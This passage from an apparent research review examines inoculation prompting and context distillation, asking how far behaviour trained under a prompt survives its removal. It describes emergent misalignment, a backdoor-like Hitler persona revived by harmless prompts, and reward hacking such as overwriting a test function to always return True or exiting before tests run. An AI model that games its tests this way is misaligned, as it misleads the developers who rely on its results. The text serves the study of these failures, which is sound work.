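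A model without this training might also misbehave when told that it is evil, so harmless prompts are better evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt and tested them with harmless ones. The prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI." brought out misaligned answers. Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor copies finetuned on secure code responded this way.

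Dubiński and colleagues obtained clearer numbers with a dataset in which 90 answers match Adolf Hitler's biography without naming him, for instance by giving Wagner as a favourite composer. Those 90 questions all request an unusual answer format, and another 3,000 examples are ordinary. After finetuning on this data, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31 per cent of answers to questions that requested that format. They then repeated the training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the prompt, four of ten models never claimed to be Hitler, and three did so at most 1 per cent of the time. They left one failed run out of the rest of their analysis.

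When the researchers restored the prompt, the rate rose to nearly 100 per cent, compared with 31 per cent for ordinary finetuning. The prompt does not mention Hitler, so the models must have learned the persona and connected it to the prompt. Even the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the persona back. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so up to 90 per cent of the time.

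The training prompt also affects how easily this happens. Dubiński and colleagues tried another one that asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the twentieth century might. Training with it suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought the persona back.

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, sorted these accidental triggers into kinds. In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on capitalised French with the prompt "You write every response in ALL CAPS." They then looked for capitals under prompts that should not call for them:

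- a negation, such as "You do not write every response in ALL CAPS."
- a sentence of the same form, such as "You write every response in bold."
- a harmless sentence that shares a key word, such as a description of a typographer who debates when capitals help readers
- a role from a related field, such as a writer of advertising slogans

Across this experiment and two on dangerous sports advice, one of which used the larger Qwen3-32B, all four kinds of prompt brought back unwanted behaviour in models trained with inoculation prompts. The behaviour is therefore less closely tied to its training prompt than if the models had learned to do it only when asked, since a model can also do it when told not to.

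Riché and colleagues' alternative replaces the prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They train one adapter on the unwanted trait alone, then freeze it and leave it attached while they train a second adapter on the task. They discard the first adapter before the model is used. In the same three experiments, the basic version of this method created no new accidental triggers. This suggests that the triggers come from the training prompt, because the method uses no such prompt but is otherwise similar to inoculation prompting. On average, the basic version preserved less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did, although the uncertainty in that comparison was large.

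### Prompts too weak to work

Inoculation also fails if the model cannot or will not follow the prompt. Riché and colleagues tested three such cases. They asked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to write in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount that depends on its position in the word, which it could not do on request. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for hate speech, which its safety training led it to refuse. And they told Gemma-2-27B, a base model not trained to follow instructions, to flatter the user. In all three cases, the model learned the unwanted behaviour from its training answers despite the prompt, and showed it later.

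These failures fit the idea that a prompt can keep a behaviour tied to it only if it elicits that behaviour in the first place. Wichers and colleagues likewise found that prompts with greater elicitation strength usually inoculated better, and they propose a mathematical model of why. Their coding experiment is an exception, because none of the prompts made the Qwen2 model cheat before training, yet some still inoculated it.

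Any fixed training prompt may have a weaker effect of this kind. According to Riché and colleagues, earlier work by Riché and Warncke (2026) found that such prompts can also make traits they do not describe conditional. A model may show less of everything it learned when its input no longer looks like its training input. The control experiment by Riché and colleagues is consistent with this. An adapter that carried an irrelevant trait reduced both the wanted and the unwanted behaviour after its removal, though it suppressed the unwanted behaviour much less than the matching adapter did. An adapter with random weights had almost no effect.

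This general effect could account for part of the 3B puzzle solver's removal gap. The scoring rules came before every training puzzle, so removing them made the input different from what the model had trained on, whether or not it had used the rules' meaning.

### When the model writes its own answers

In reinforcement learning, the prompt also affects which answers the model samples, so asking the model to cheat makes it cheat more, and the scoring program may then reward the cheating. In one prompt from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers openly ask the model to cheat on coding tasks whenever it can, for example by exiting before the tests run or by returning the expected outputs directly, and say that this will help the developers understand their environments.

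The best-known result comes from MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, who studied cheating in the company's own reinforcement learning environments in late 2025. According to Riché and colleagues, an inoculation prompt that presented the cheating as acceptable reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the models still learned to cheat. Riché and colleagues define inoculation prompting as a method that removes the prompt for the test. But the percentage measures the reduction in broader misbehaviour, not how often the models cheated on their original tasks without the prompt, so it doesn't give a removal gap for the behaviour that the reward had trained.

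*Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models in an environment that gives them some numbers and a target, and checks their solutions with a function in a test file. During training only, the prompt included a hint that the model could overwrite this function so that it always returned True. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B both exploited this loophole nearly 100 per cent of the time with the hint and almost never without it. The paper describes the behaviour as "prompt-conditioned rather than deeply internalized".

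That removal gap of almost 100 points is far larger than any in the puzzle or agent studies, and it shows that the cheating depended on the hint. Showing that the hint also protected the models would require comparing them with models trained on the same tasks without it, and those models might never have found the loophole.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a less successful attempt, also on coding tasks. After reinforcement learning with a system prompt that favoured cheating, the model still cheated 23.3 per cent of the time under the default prompt, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points. Under three other system prompts, the rates were between 39 and 45 per cent. The paper concludes that inoculation suppressed cheating "only partially and inconsistently". In this case, much of the behaviour remained after the prompt changed, which counts against a strict version of the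 view that behaviour stays tied to its training prompt.

In recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, the model samples its answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, so most of them should be good. The algorithm then updates the weights as though the model had answered under a prompt that encourages misbehaviour. If a bad answer earns a high score, the update makes it more probable under a prompt that already encourages it.

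Riché and colleagues write that this contrast between the two prompts strengthens inoculation, and Tan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that inoculation can reduce the exploitation of flawed rewards in reinforcement learning. Neither group gives the test prompt or a rate of misbehaviour without it. The method is still relevant here because it uses one prompt to shape the answers and pairs them with a different prompt in training. Plain prompted training uses the same prompt for both, which makes it hard to tell which use causes a removal gap.

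Dubiński and colleagues used supervised finetuning to imitate one feature of reinforcement learning. They prompted GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, then finetuned it on its own answers with the same prompt. Before finetuning, they discarded every answer that contained a word beginning with "a", so that the model would have something to learn. For comparison, they finetuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from Qwen3-32B.

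When the researchers restored the training prompt, about 12 per cent of the first copy's answers to the usual open questions were misaligned, compared with about 22 per cent for the copy that had imitated Qwen. Similar prompts and prompts with the opposite meaning did not bring out any misalignment in the model that had trained on its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not. Reinforcement learning may therefore produce fewer accidental triggers than supervised finetuning, but this experiment gives no reason to expect that it stops the behaviour from depending on the exact training prompt.

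### Requests and descriptions of the score

These results may have little bearing on the puzzle experiment. Most inoculation prompts ask for the behaviour outright, so it is easy to see why a model that learns to obey the request would stop when the request is removed. The scoring rules that Zhang and colleagues added only state how many points each kind of answer earns, and it is less clear why removing them would make a model stop solving puzzles.

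The distinction is less sharp than it looks, however, because several of the prompts that worked as inoculation made no request:

- In the restaurant experiment, Wichers and colleagues found that stating that reviews in the ambiance category had higher sentiment worked better than telling the model to rate them higher.
- One of their coding prompts told the model how its code would be judged, by whether it passed the visible test. It then told the model to make sure of that, so it mixed a description with a request. Like the other three, it did better than training with a neutral prompt and adding a warning at the test.
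- The hint in *Countdown-Code* said what the model could do and what would happen to its score. It did not tell the model to do it.
- Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had been told to love owls. The share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from about 10 to 25 per cent. A training prompt that said the model hated owls prevented this as well as one that said it loved them.

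A description can therefore be enough to tie a behaviour to a prompt, including a description of how to score well. The *Countdown-Code* result is the hardest one to explain on the capacity view. Its experiment and the puzzle experiment both used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reinforcement learning and a program that checked the answers, and both training prompts described a way to earn reward. Once the description was removed, the model trained on puzzles kept almost all of its skill, while the *Countdown-Code* model kept almost none of its cheating. Both models had the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference.

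A more likely explanation is the text that remains in the prompt during testing. A puzzle prompt without the scoring rules still includes instructions to solve the puzzle and put the answer inside tags, so even a model that had learned only to follow instructions would keep doing both. Without the hint, nothing in the *Countdown-Code* prompt suggests overwriting the test file, so the natural response is an honest attempt at the problem. The advice in the agent studies is an intermediate case, because the task still includes the goal after the advice on how to reach it is removed.

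A developer could test this explanation by adding a rule to the puzzle prompt that rewards something the rest of the prompt never mentions, such as a short answer, and training a comparison model with the same reward but without the rules. If removing the rules made the prompt-trained model's answers longer than the comparison model's but didn't reduce its accuracy, then its brevity would be tied to the prompt and its reasoning would not.

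## The view that removal has to be trained for

Without their training prompts, one 7-billion-parameter model kept nearly all of its puzzle skill and another kept almost none of its cheating. Some researchers would expect this much variation, because training only with the prompt does nothing to control how the model behaves without it. They think a developer who wants behaviour to last has to include the unprompted model in training.

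The argument starts from the quantity that plain prompted training tries to increase:

J_c(θ) = average of r(x, y), with y sampled from π_θ(y | c, x)

Here θ stands for the weights and r for the score. Later users get answers without c, and the average score of those answers is a different quantity:

J_∅(θ) = average of r(x, y), with y sampled from π_θ(y | x)

No term of J_c depends on π_θ(y | x). Adding the KL penalty doesn't change this, because the penalty compares the model with its reference copy on the same prompted input. Training on J_c may raise J_∅, lower it or leave it unchanged, and J_c doesn't reward any of these outcomes over the others.

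*SKILL0* makes the stronger claim that a model following skills in its prompt "is executing skills, not learning them". The 7-billion-parameter puzzle solver shows that this is wrong as a general rule. It is harder to dismiss the weaker claim that the puzzle solver's result was luck and that a developer shouldn't count on it.

### Training the unprompted model to match the prompted one

Context distillation makes the unprompted model the thing that training changes. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, credit the idea to Askell and colleagues (2021) and to Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022). The loss in this older, off-policy form is the forward KL divergence, which at each position sums over every possible next token v:

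KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ_v p_teacher(v) · log [p_teacher(v) / p_student(v)]

Ye and colleagues see two weaknesses in this. The student is trained to continue the teacher's text, but in use it has to continue its own, including its own mistakes. Forward KL also penalises the student heavily for giving a low probability to anything the teacher might write. A student that can't match the teacher exactly therefore spreads its probability too widely and sometimes writes things the teacher never would.

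In the on-policy form, the two models swap places in the divergence:

L(θ) = average of (1/|y|) Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ), with y sampled from π_θ(y | x)

|y| is the number of tokens in the answer, and y_<t is the part before token t. This reverse KL is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely, so the student learns to avoid such tokens and does not have to cover everything the teacher might say.

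One of the tasks is Frozen Lake, a game in which the player crosses a small grid to a goal without stepping into a hole. The prompt c is a list of lessons about the game. A training step goes as follows:

1. The student sees the board without the lessons, and writes its reasoning and its move.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the starting model, receives the lessons, the board and the student's text. It writes nothing, but computes how probable it would have found each possible next token at every position.
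3. The training program compares the two sets of probabilities at each position, using the 256 tokens that the student considers most likely.
4. The optimiser adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average difference.

Suppose the student is about to name its move and gives "right" a probability of 0.6, "down" 0.3 and "up" 0.1. The lessons warn about the hole on the right, so the teacher's probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The loss at this token is

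0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.7) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.659 − 0.254 + 0 = 0.405

The update moves probability from "right" to "down", and the loss reaches zero when the student without the lessons gives the same probabilities as the teacher with them. Each token has its own target, whereas GRPO gives all the tokens of an answer a single score. This training also doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

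### Accuracy after distillation

For the maths problems and games, Ye and colleagues had a model attempt 30 problems and write a general lesson from each, for instance that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. They scored many lists of these lessons on other problems and used the best list. For medical questions and the detection of hateful or offensive posts, they took system prompts that an earlier project had optimised. Training lasted 50 steps.

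| Task and model | Starting model without c (%) | Starting model with c (%) | Off-policy student without c (%) | On-policy student without c (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 75.0 | 79.0 | 79.5 | 80.9 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 6.3 | 31.4 | 35.2 | 38.3 |
| Sokoban (box-pushing), Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 9.4 | 48.4 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| Medical questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
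| Offensive posts, Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |

The net benefit of on-policy distillation can be read from this table as the gain over the starting model, which was 6 to 45 points. The starting model serves as the comparison because training without c would not change it. If the teacher is a frozen copy of the student and neither has c, their probabilities are identical and the loss is zero.

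The students also did better without c than the starting model did with it. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the extra problems the students saw during training.

Some of these numbers are too high because of how the researchers chose the final model. In the maths and game experiments, they saved the student every two steps and kept the version with the highest test accuracy, so each result is the best of about 25. With only 128 test games, chance could explain the on-policy method's lead of 2 or 3 points over the off-policy one, but not a rise from 9 to 54 per cent. The on-policy method did better in eight of nine comparisons across all the models and tasks with a selected list or optimised prompt.

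In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used the same method on the same kinds of task, but averaged the last three saved versions of each student. Accuracy without c rose in 11 of their 14 combinations of task and model pair. With different advice in the prompt, Qwen3-8B gained only 1.6 points in maths.

One failure was Qwen3-8B on medical questions. The optimised system prompt was "You are a helpful assistant." It raised the starting model's accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the student had little improvement to learn from the prompted teacher. After distillation, the student was 1.9 points worse than the starting model.

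Keeping the teacher frozen also mattered. When Ye and colleagues let the teacher change along with the student, accuracy on Sokoban was 18.8 per cent, compared with 53.9 per cent with a frozen teacher, and training could become unstable.

### Sampling with the prompt and updating without it

A developer who already uses GRPO might look for a shortcut. The model could write its answers with c, and the algorithm could delete c from the input before raising the probability of the good ones. The trouble is that GRPO's update assumes the answers came from the same distribution that it is changing. To correct for a mismatch, it has to weight each answer by a ratio:

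ρ = π_θ(y | x) / π_old(y | c, x)

π_old is the model as it was when it wrote the answer. In ordinary GRPO, both probabilities depend on the same input, so ρ starts at 1. With the prompt deleted, it can start almost anywhere. If an answer has 200 tokens and each is 2 per cent less likely without c, then ρ = 0.98^200, or about 0.018. If each token is 2 per cent more likely, ρ is about 52. Small differences per token multiply into enormous ones.

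GRPO clips this ratio to keep its steps small. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, write the clipped objective for an answer with advantage A as

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high)·A )

With both limits set at 0.2, an answer affects the weights as follows, where 1 is the normal strength of an update:

| | ρ = 0.018 | ρ = 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer (A above 0) | 0.018 | 0 |
| Bad answer (A below 0) | 0 | 52 |

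Clipping has no effect on the update from a good answer that is much less likely without the prompt, and getting such answers is the reason for using a prompt. It also doesn't limit the update in the bottom right cell, where a single bad answer could outweigh the rest of the batch.

Many implementations, including the one in *SKILL0*, compute a separate ratio for each token. This avoids the problem when the prompt affects all tokens equally, because each ratio is then 0.98, well inside the limits. But a prompt rarely affects all tokens equally. The same overall ratio of 0.018 could come from 195 tokens that don't depend on c at all and five that are each 55 per cent less likely without it. Those five are the tokens the model most needs to learn, but they would get less than half the normal update in a good answer and none in a bad one.

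Loosening the upper limit has its own drawback. Qu and colleagues loosened it in ordinary reinforcement learning, hoping the model would learn more from rare successes. The model's choice of tokens became increasingly random, and it solved hardly any more problems.

Another option is to leave out the correction and treat the answers as if the model had written them without c. The update then mostly trains the model to imitate good prompted answers, and is no longer an estimate of how to raise J_∅. Recontextualisation does something similar with its two prompts.

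Distillation avoids the ratio. In on-policy distillation, the student generates text and is trained on it without c, so there is no mismatch to correct, and c affects only the targets. In off-policy distillation, the student imitates the teacher's tokens with full weight, however low the probability it assigns them, but it therefore trains on text it would not have generated itself.

### Withdrawing the prompt in stages

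GRPO can also train the unprompted model if the prompt shrinks during training. Each update uses the same input for sampling and learning, so the ratio starts at 1, and by the end GRPO optimises J_∅ directly.

The agents in *SKILL0*, which did slightly better after the skill files were removed from their prompt, were trained this way. The schedule limits how many skill files the prompt can contain at each stage. With N files and S stages, the limit in stage s is N·(S − s)/(S − 1), rounded up. Six files and three stages give limits of 6, 3 and 0. Every 10 steps, the researchers tested the agent with and without each file on a set of related tasks. They discarded files that no longer helped and kept the most useful of the rest, up to the limit.

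In these tests, the files helped little at first because the agent had not yet learned to use them. They then helped more for a while, and less as the limit fell. If this pattern is general, a developer who stops halfway through such a schedule could end up with a model that needs its prompt more than it did at the start.

Training without skills in the final stage was not sufficient by itself. When the researchers chose the skill files at random instead of by usefulness, the agent succeeded 76.6 per cent of the time with skills and 62.9 per cent without. This 13.7-point gap remained even though the agent had spent the last third of its training without any skills. The contents of the prompt earlier in training evidently mattered too.

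The number of stages can matter just as much. Ye, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models*, taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions with a search engine. The model reached 75.4 per cent accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA when they cut the worked examples in the training prompt from three to two to none, but 20.8 per cent when they added a one-example stage before the final stage.

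This is surprising because the second schedule is more gradual. The researchers think the stage with one example taught the model to stop searching too early, since it finished more than 80 per cent of questions within two rounds of search. There is only one comparison, so the training run could also have gone wrong for some other reason.

The internalization blindness that Lin and colleagues describe also affects fixed schedules. Testing with and without a skill measures its average usefulness, which helps decide when to withdraw it, but can't show whether a particular success depended on it. Their method, SKILLC, learns from the contrast between successes that depended on the skill and those that didn't.

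### Mixing prompted and unprompted questions

A developer can also include the prompt in some training questions and leave it out of others, instead of changing it over time. Qu and colleagues did this with maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all 128 attempts. Such problems give ordinary GRPO no training signal.

For each problem, they took a solution from a person or another reliable source and looked for the shortest opening that let the model finish correctly at least once. They added this opening to the prompt and instructed the model to continue from it. Half of the training set was these guided problems, and the other half was the same problems without guidance. They never trained the model to reproduce the text of the solutions.

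After this training, the model solved more of the hard problems without guidance. The share solved within eight attempts was about 13 per cent higher than when the researchers mixed in easier problems instead. On recent competition problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 48 per cent for the starting model to 58 per cent.

The unguided half of the training set is meant to train the model for removal, but it can't have started the improvement. While every unguided attempt fails, those problems don't change the weights, and the model learns almost entirely from the guided ones. The first unguided successes must therefore come mainly from guided learning that carried over, with the occasional one due to luck. The unguided half can strengthen these successes only after they appear. The method therefore depends on the same carry-over that the view in this section treats as unreliable.

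The side effect was also easy to weaken. When Qu and colleagues told the model to continue without repeating or referring to any of the given steps, it solved more guided problems but did worse on the unguided ones, even though the proportions of the mixture had not changed.

*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (Agashe, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) combined mixing with withdrawal. At the start of training, each question had a 50 per cent chance of coming with two solved examples, and this chance fell steadily to zero. The paper compared this method with ordinary training, using three runs of each. It tested both models without examples, so the differences in accuracy measure the method's net benefit. The accuracies below are for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on five kinds of puzzle. RLOO is an algorithm similar to GRPO that compares each answer's score with the average score of the other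 answers in its group.

| Task | GRPO (%) | GRPO with examples in training (%) | RLOO (%) | RLOO with examples in training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the rule behind number sequences | 26.0 | 30.7 | 10.3 | 8.0 |
| Transforming a grid of numbers | 6.0 | 8.0 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| Spelling a word backwards | 51.0 | 52.7 | 63.7 | 89.7 |
| Sorting words | 53.3 | 75.7 | 20.3 | 67.3 |
| Making 24 from four numbers | 48.0 | 60.7 | 23.0 | 66.0 |

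With GRPO, the examples helped on every task, and this was also true for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With RLOO, the net benefit ranged from −7 to +47 points for the same model and sets of examples. The two largest gains came on tasks where, without examples, RLOO had done much worse than GRPO, so the examples may have helped partly by rescuing training runs that were going badly.

Agashe and colleagues withheld the examples from some questions because they feared that the model would otherwise come to depend on them. They may be right, but they did not train a model with examples in every prompt throughout training, so their results don't show how much the mixing and withdrawal contributed.

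### When the prompt contains the solution

In the distillation experiments above, c was general advice that could apply to any question of its kind. Other researchers give the teacher a worked solution to the question the student is attempting. Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* that this can make the student worse. They studied five models that write long chains of reasoning before answering, and all five lost accuracy on competition maths. The losses ranged from 0.8 percentage points for OLMo-7B-Think to 6.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which fell from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent.

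To find the cause, they distilled Qwen3-1.7B from a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. The student improved to 39.2 per cent when the teacher saw only the question, but fell to 35.0 per cent when the teacher also saw the solution. Both runs had the same length limit on training answers, so the limit alone can't explain the loss. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it the whole solution.

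A teacher model with the solution in its prompt gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", which often come just before a model checks a step or tries another approach. The student learns to avoid these words, although it doesn't have the solution and still needs to check its work. Kaur and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher gave no single token a probability above 0.25, which they treat as points where the reasoning could branch. With the full solution in the prompt, the typical share of such positions in a Qwen3-4B answer fell from about 8 per cent to 3.5 per cent.

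The trained students wrote shorter answers. They did as well as their starting models or better when the limit was 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but lost their advantage when it was above 30,000, so a test with only a short limit would have missed the harm.

So the unprompted model needs both the right kind of training input and targets it can reach without c. A student can learn a general lesson about remainders and apply it to new questions, but it can't learn to know the solution to an unseen question in advance. This probably explains why Qwen3-8B gained from general advice in the experiments by Ye and colleagues but lost 5.7 points in the other study, where its teacher had full solutions, although the two studies also used different training lengths and test problems.

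### Giving a distilled model its prompt back

Wang and colleagues found that a model that had absorbed its prompt often did worse when given the prompt again. They distilled Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Sokoban with a list of rules and strategies. Before training, the list raised the model's success rate from 5.5 to 43.0 per cent. After training, the model won 51.8 per cent of games without the list and 40.6 per cent with it, a removal gap of about −11 points.

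They call this context-induced degradation. The model lacks context invariance, the property of giving the same distribution of answers with c as without it: π_θ(y | x) ≈ π_θ(y | c, x). They measure harm as the share of questions answered correctly without c that the model gets wrong once c is back.

The 14 settings fell into three groups:

- In eight, restoring c lowered accuracy and the rate of harm was high.
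- In some others, c still improved accuracy, which suggests that the student had not fully absorbed it.
- In the rest, c made little difference either way.

The cause is that context distillation trains the student without c, and no term of the loss depends on what the student does with c in its input. Plain prompted training has the opposite problem because its objective leaves out behaviour without c. With either method, behaviour can go wrong in the condition the objective leaves out.

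However, the harm rates in the games and maths may partly reflect chance, because the model samples its answers at random and can succeed once and fail the next time. If it solved a problem half the time with or without c, its behaviour would be perfectly invariant, yet half of its successes would count as harmed. Much of Qwen3-1.7B's 15.9 per cent harm rate in maths may be noise, since its accuracy was almost identical in the two tests, at 61.7 and 61.6 per cent.

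The medical and offensive-post tests avoid this problem because the model always chose its most probable token. Harm in these tests ranged from 3.7 to 15.7 per cent. The worst case was Llama-3.2-3B, which scored 74.8 per cent on medical questions without its prompt and 65.3 per cent with it.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a second term to the distillation loss:

L = L_distillation + β · KL( sg[π_θ(· | x)] ‖ π_θ(· | c, x) )

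The first distribution inside the KL is the student's output without c. The operator sg ("stop-gradient") treats it as fixed, so this term can only pull the prompted output towards the unprompted one. β sets the strength of the pull and was 0.5 in most settings. The method reuses answers the student has already written and needs only one extra pass through the model at each step.

The new term also limits how much c can change the results. If the KL between the two distributions over whole answers averages K, then restoring c changes the probability of a correct answer by at most √(K/2) on average. To guarantee an average change of no more than 10 percentage points, K must be 0.02 or less, which is an average of 0.0001 per token for a 200-token answer.

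Anchoring reduced harm in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. Three of the game settings account for much of that average, and the median reduction was just under 4 points. The largest reduction was in Sokoban with a larger teacher and a smaller student, where harm fell from 35.7 to 2.4 per cent. Accuracy without c stayed about the same or improved. Each setting had only one training run, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

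As an alternative, Wang and colleagues matched both the prompted and the unprompted student to the teacher in one setting, but this worked less well. Accuracy with c dropped to about 66 per cent early in training, then slowly recovered. They suggest that when the teacher has several good ways to answer, the prompted and unprompted student can each settle on a different one.

Anchoring did the most damage on Frozen Lake with the larger teacher and the smaller student. After ordinary distillation, that student won 73.4 per cent of its games without the advice and 86.5 per cent with it. Anchoring raised the win rate without the advice to 74.5 per cent but cut the win rate with it to 70.1 per cent, because it pulled the better behaviour towards the worse one. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much the student has already absorbed.

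## What carries learning from the prompted to the unprompted model

The 7-billion-parameter puzzle solver was trained only with the scoring rules in its prompt, yet it kept nearly all of its skill when they were removed. The same weights produce its prompted and unprompted answers, and the three views differ on how far improvements in the prompted answers carry over to the unprompted ones. For one small update, a short calculation gives the size of this effect.

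### The effect of a single update

Suppose the model samples answer y with the prompt c in its input, and the answer receives advantage A. Leaving out clipping and the KL term, the update moves the weights θ by

Δθ = η · A · g_c, with g_c = ∇_θ log π_θ(y | c, x)

Here η is the step size. The gradient g_c lists how fast the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight. Let g_∅ be the corresponding list without the prompt, ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x). A small movement of the weights changes a log-probability by the inner product of its gradient with that movement, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up. So

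Δ log π_θ(y | x) ≈ η · A · (g_∅ · g_c)

With the prompt in the input, the same update changes the log-probability by η · A · (g_c · g_c). Dividing one by the other gives the share of the improvement that carries over:

carry-over = (g_∅ · g_c) / (g_c · g_c)

The share is 1 if the two gradients are identical and 0 if the two log-probabilities depend on separate weights. It can also be negative, in which case training with the prompt makes the same answer less likely without the prompt. A real GRPO step adds up the effects of many answers to many questions, and most optimisers rescale the gradient, but the inner products still determine what carries over.

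The last layer of the model shows when the product is large. This layer turns a hidden state h, the list of numbers that represents the text so far, into a score for each possible next token. Its gradient combines h with an error e, which is 1 − p for the token in the answer, where p is that token's probability, and minus the probability for every other token. For one token, the inner product over this layer's weights splits into two factors:

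g_∅ · g_c = (h_∅ · h_c) × (e_∅ · e_c)

The gradients of the model's other weight matrices have the same form, with their own inputs and errors. The product is therefore large if the prompt changes the model's internal states only slightly and the model still has errors to correct both with and without the prompt. A prompt that raises the token's probability from 12 to 95 per cent cuts the error 1 − p from 0.88 to 0.05, so the model learns little from training with it, although what it does learn may carry over well.

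In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the first factor. They finetuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five sets of harmful advice, using the "malicious, evil" training prompt. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time without a system prompt and 48.1 per cent of the time with the training prompt. The researchers then tried many other prompts and, for each one, compared the model's hidden state just before its answer with the average hidden state on the training examples.

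| Rank correlation with how often the behaviour returned | Harmful advice, 7B | Harmful advice, 14B | Capital letters, 7B | Capital letters, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Similarity of the prompts' text | 0.67 | 0.51 | −0.24 | −0.19 |

So behaviour learned with one prompt tends to appear with another if the model represents the two inputs similarly, even when their wording has little in common. This is consistent with the first factor. The evidence is indirect, though, because Kwon and colleagues compared hidden states after training and did not measure gradients. They also chose the layer with the highest correlation, and they used the raw rate of misbehaviour instead of its increase over the original model, even though some of their prompts, such as "You give bad advice", might bring out bad answers from any model.

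### A behaviour with two logits

A toy model illustrates how these small effects add up over a training run, though it does not describe a real network. A behaviour has logit a without the prompt and a + b with it, so b measures elicitation strength. A logit z corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training with the prompt raises a + b, which depends equally on a and b, so both rise by the same amount. Training stops when the prompted logit reaches 3, a probability of 0.95.

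| Effect of the prompt before training | a | b | Probability before, with prompt | Probability before, without | Probability after, with prompt | Probability after, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Already elicits the behaviour | −2 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Discourages the behaviour | −2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Brings out a very rare behaviour | −10 | 8 | 0.12 | 0.00005 | 0.95 | 0.0006 |

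If the prompt has no effect at first, the prompted logit has to rise by 5, and *a* rises by half of that. If the prompt already elicits the behaviour, the logit has to rise by only 1, so *a* hardly changes. If the prompt discourages the behaviour, the logit has to rise the most, so *a* also rises the most, and more of the behaviour remains when the prompt is removed.

In the bottom row, the unprompted logit rises as much as in the top row, but the behaviour remains extremely rare without the prompt. The cheating in *Countdown-Code* may be a case like this, where even substantial carry-over would be invisible.

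In the toy, a and b share the movement equally, but they need not in real models. Before training, the 7B puzzle solver solved about 10 per cent of puzzles with three to seven people. After training, it solved about 66 per cent with the rules and 65 per cent without them. On the toy's scale, a rose by about 2.8 and b by less than 0.1. An equal split would have produced a much larger removal gap.

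The toy model also assumes that training always reaches its target, however rarely the model initially samples the behaviour. But reinforcement learning can't reward an answer that the model never gives. If the assumption held, a developer would do best to train without the prompt, since a would then go straight to 3 and the unprompted probability to 0.95. The toy model can therefore explain why a skill survives the removal of the prompt, but not why the 7B puzzle solver did better than the model trained without the rules.

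### Elicitation strength as a predictor

Wichers and colleagues propose a more general version in an appendix. They write T for the extent to which a model shows a trait, and assume that training brings it to a level T* set by the training data. With subscripts 0 and 1 for before and after training, their equation is

T₁(without c) − T₀(without c) = k · [T* − T₀(with c)]

The factor k is the change in the trait measured without the prompt, divided by the change measured with it. The toy model is the special case in which k is ½ and the trait is measured in logits. If k and the data stay fixed, a prompt that elicits more of the trait before training should leave less of it after training, once the prompt is removed.

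To test this, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt elicited the bad habit before training, then correlated that strength with how well the prompt worked as an inoculation. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for the Reddit replies, and 0.57 for both the arithmetic task and a version of the coding task with Mixtral, an instruction-tuned model. The measure of success varied by task. It was the share of correct solutions for the coding task and accuracy for the reviews, so a prompt could also score well on these two by doing less harm to the useful skill.

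In the arithmetic task, every prompt that produced no extra agreement before training failed as an inoculation. Three prompts that produced a lot of agreement also worked badly, so strong elicitation was not enough. However, a worked example of cheating inoculated well even though it elicited no cheating from Mixtral before training.

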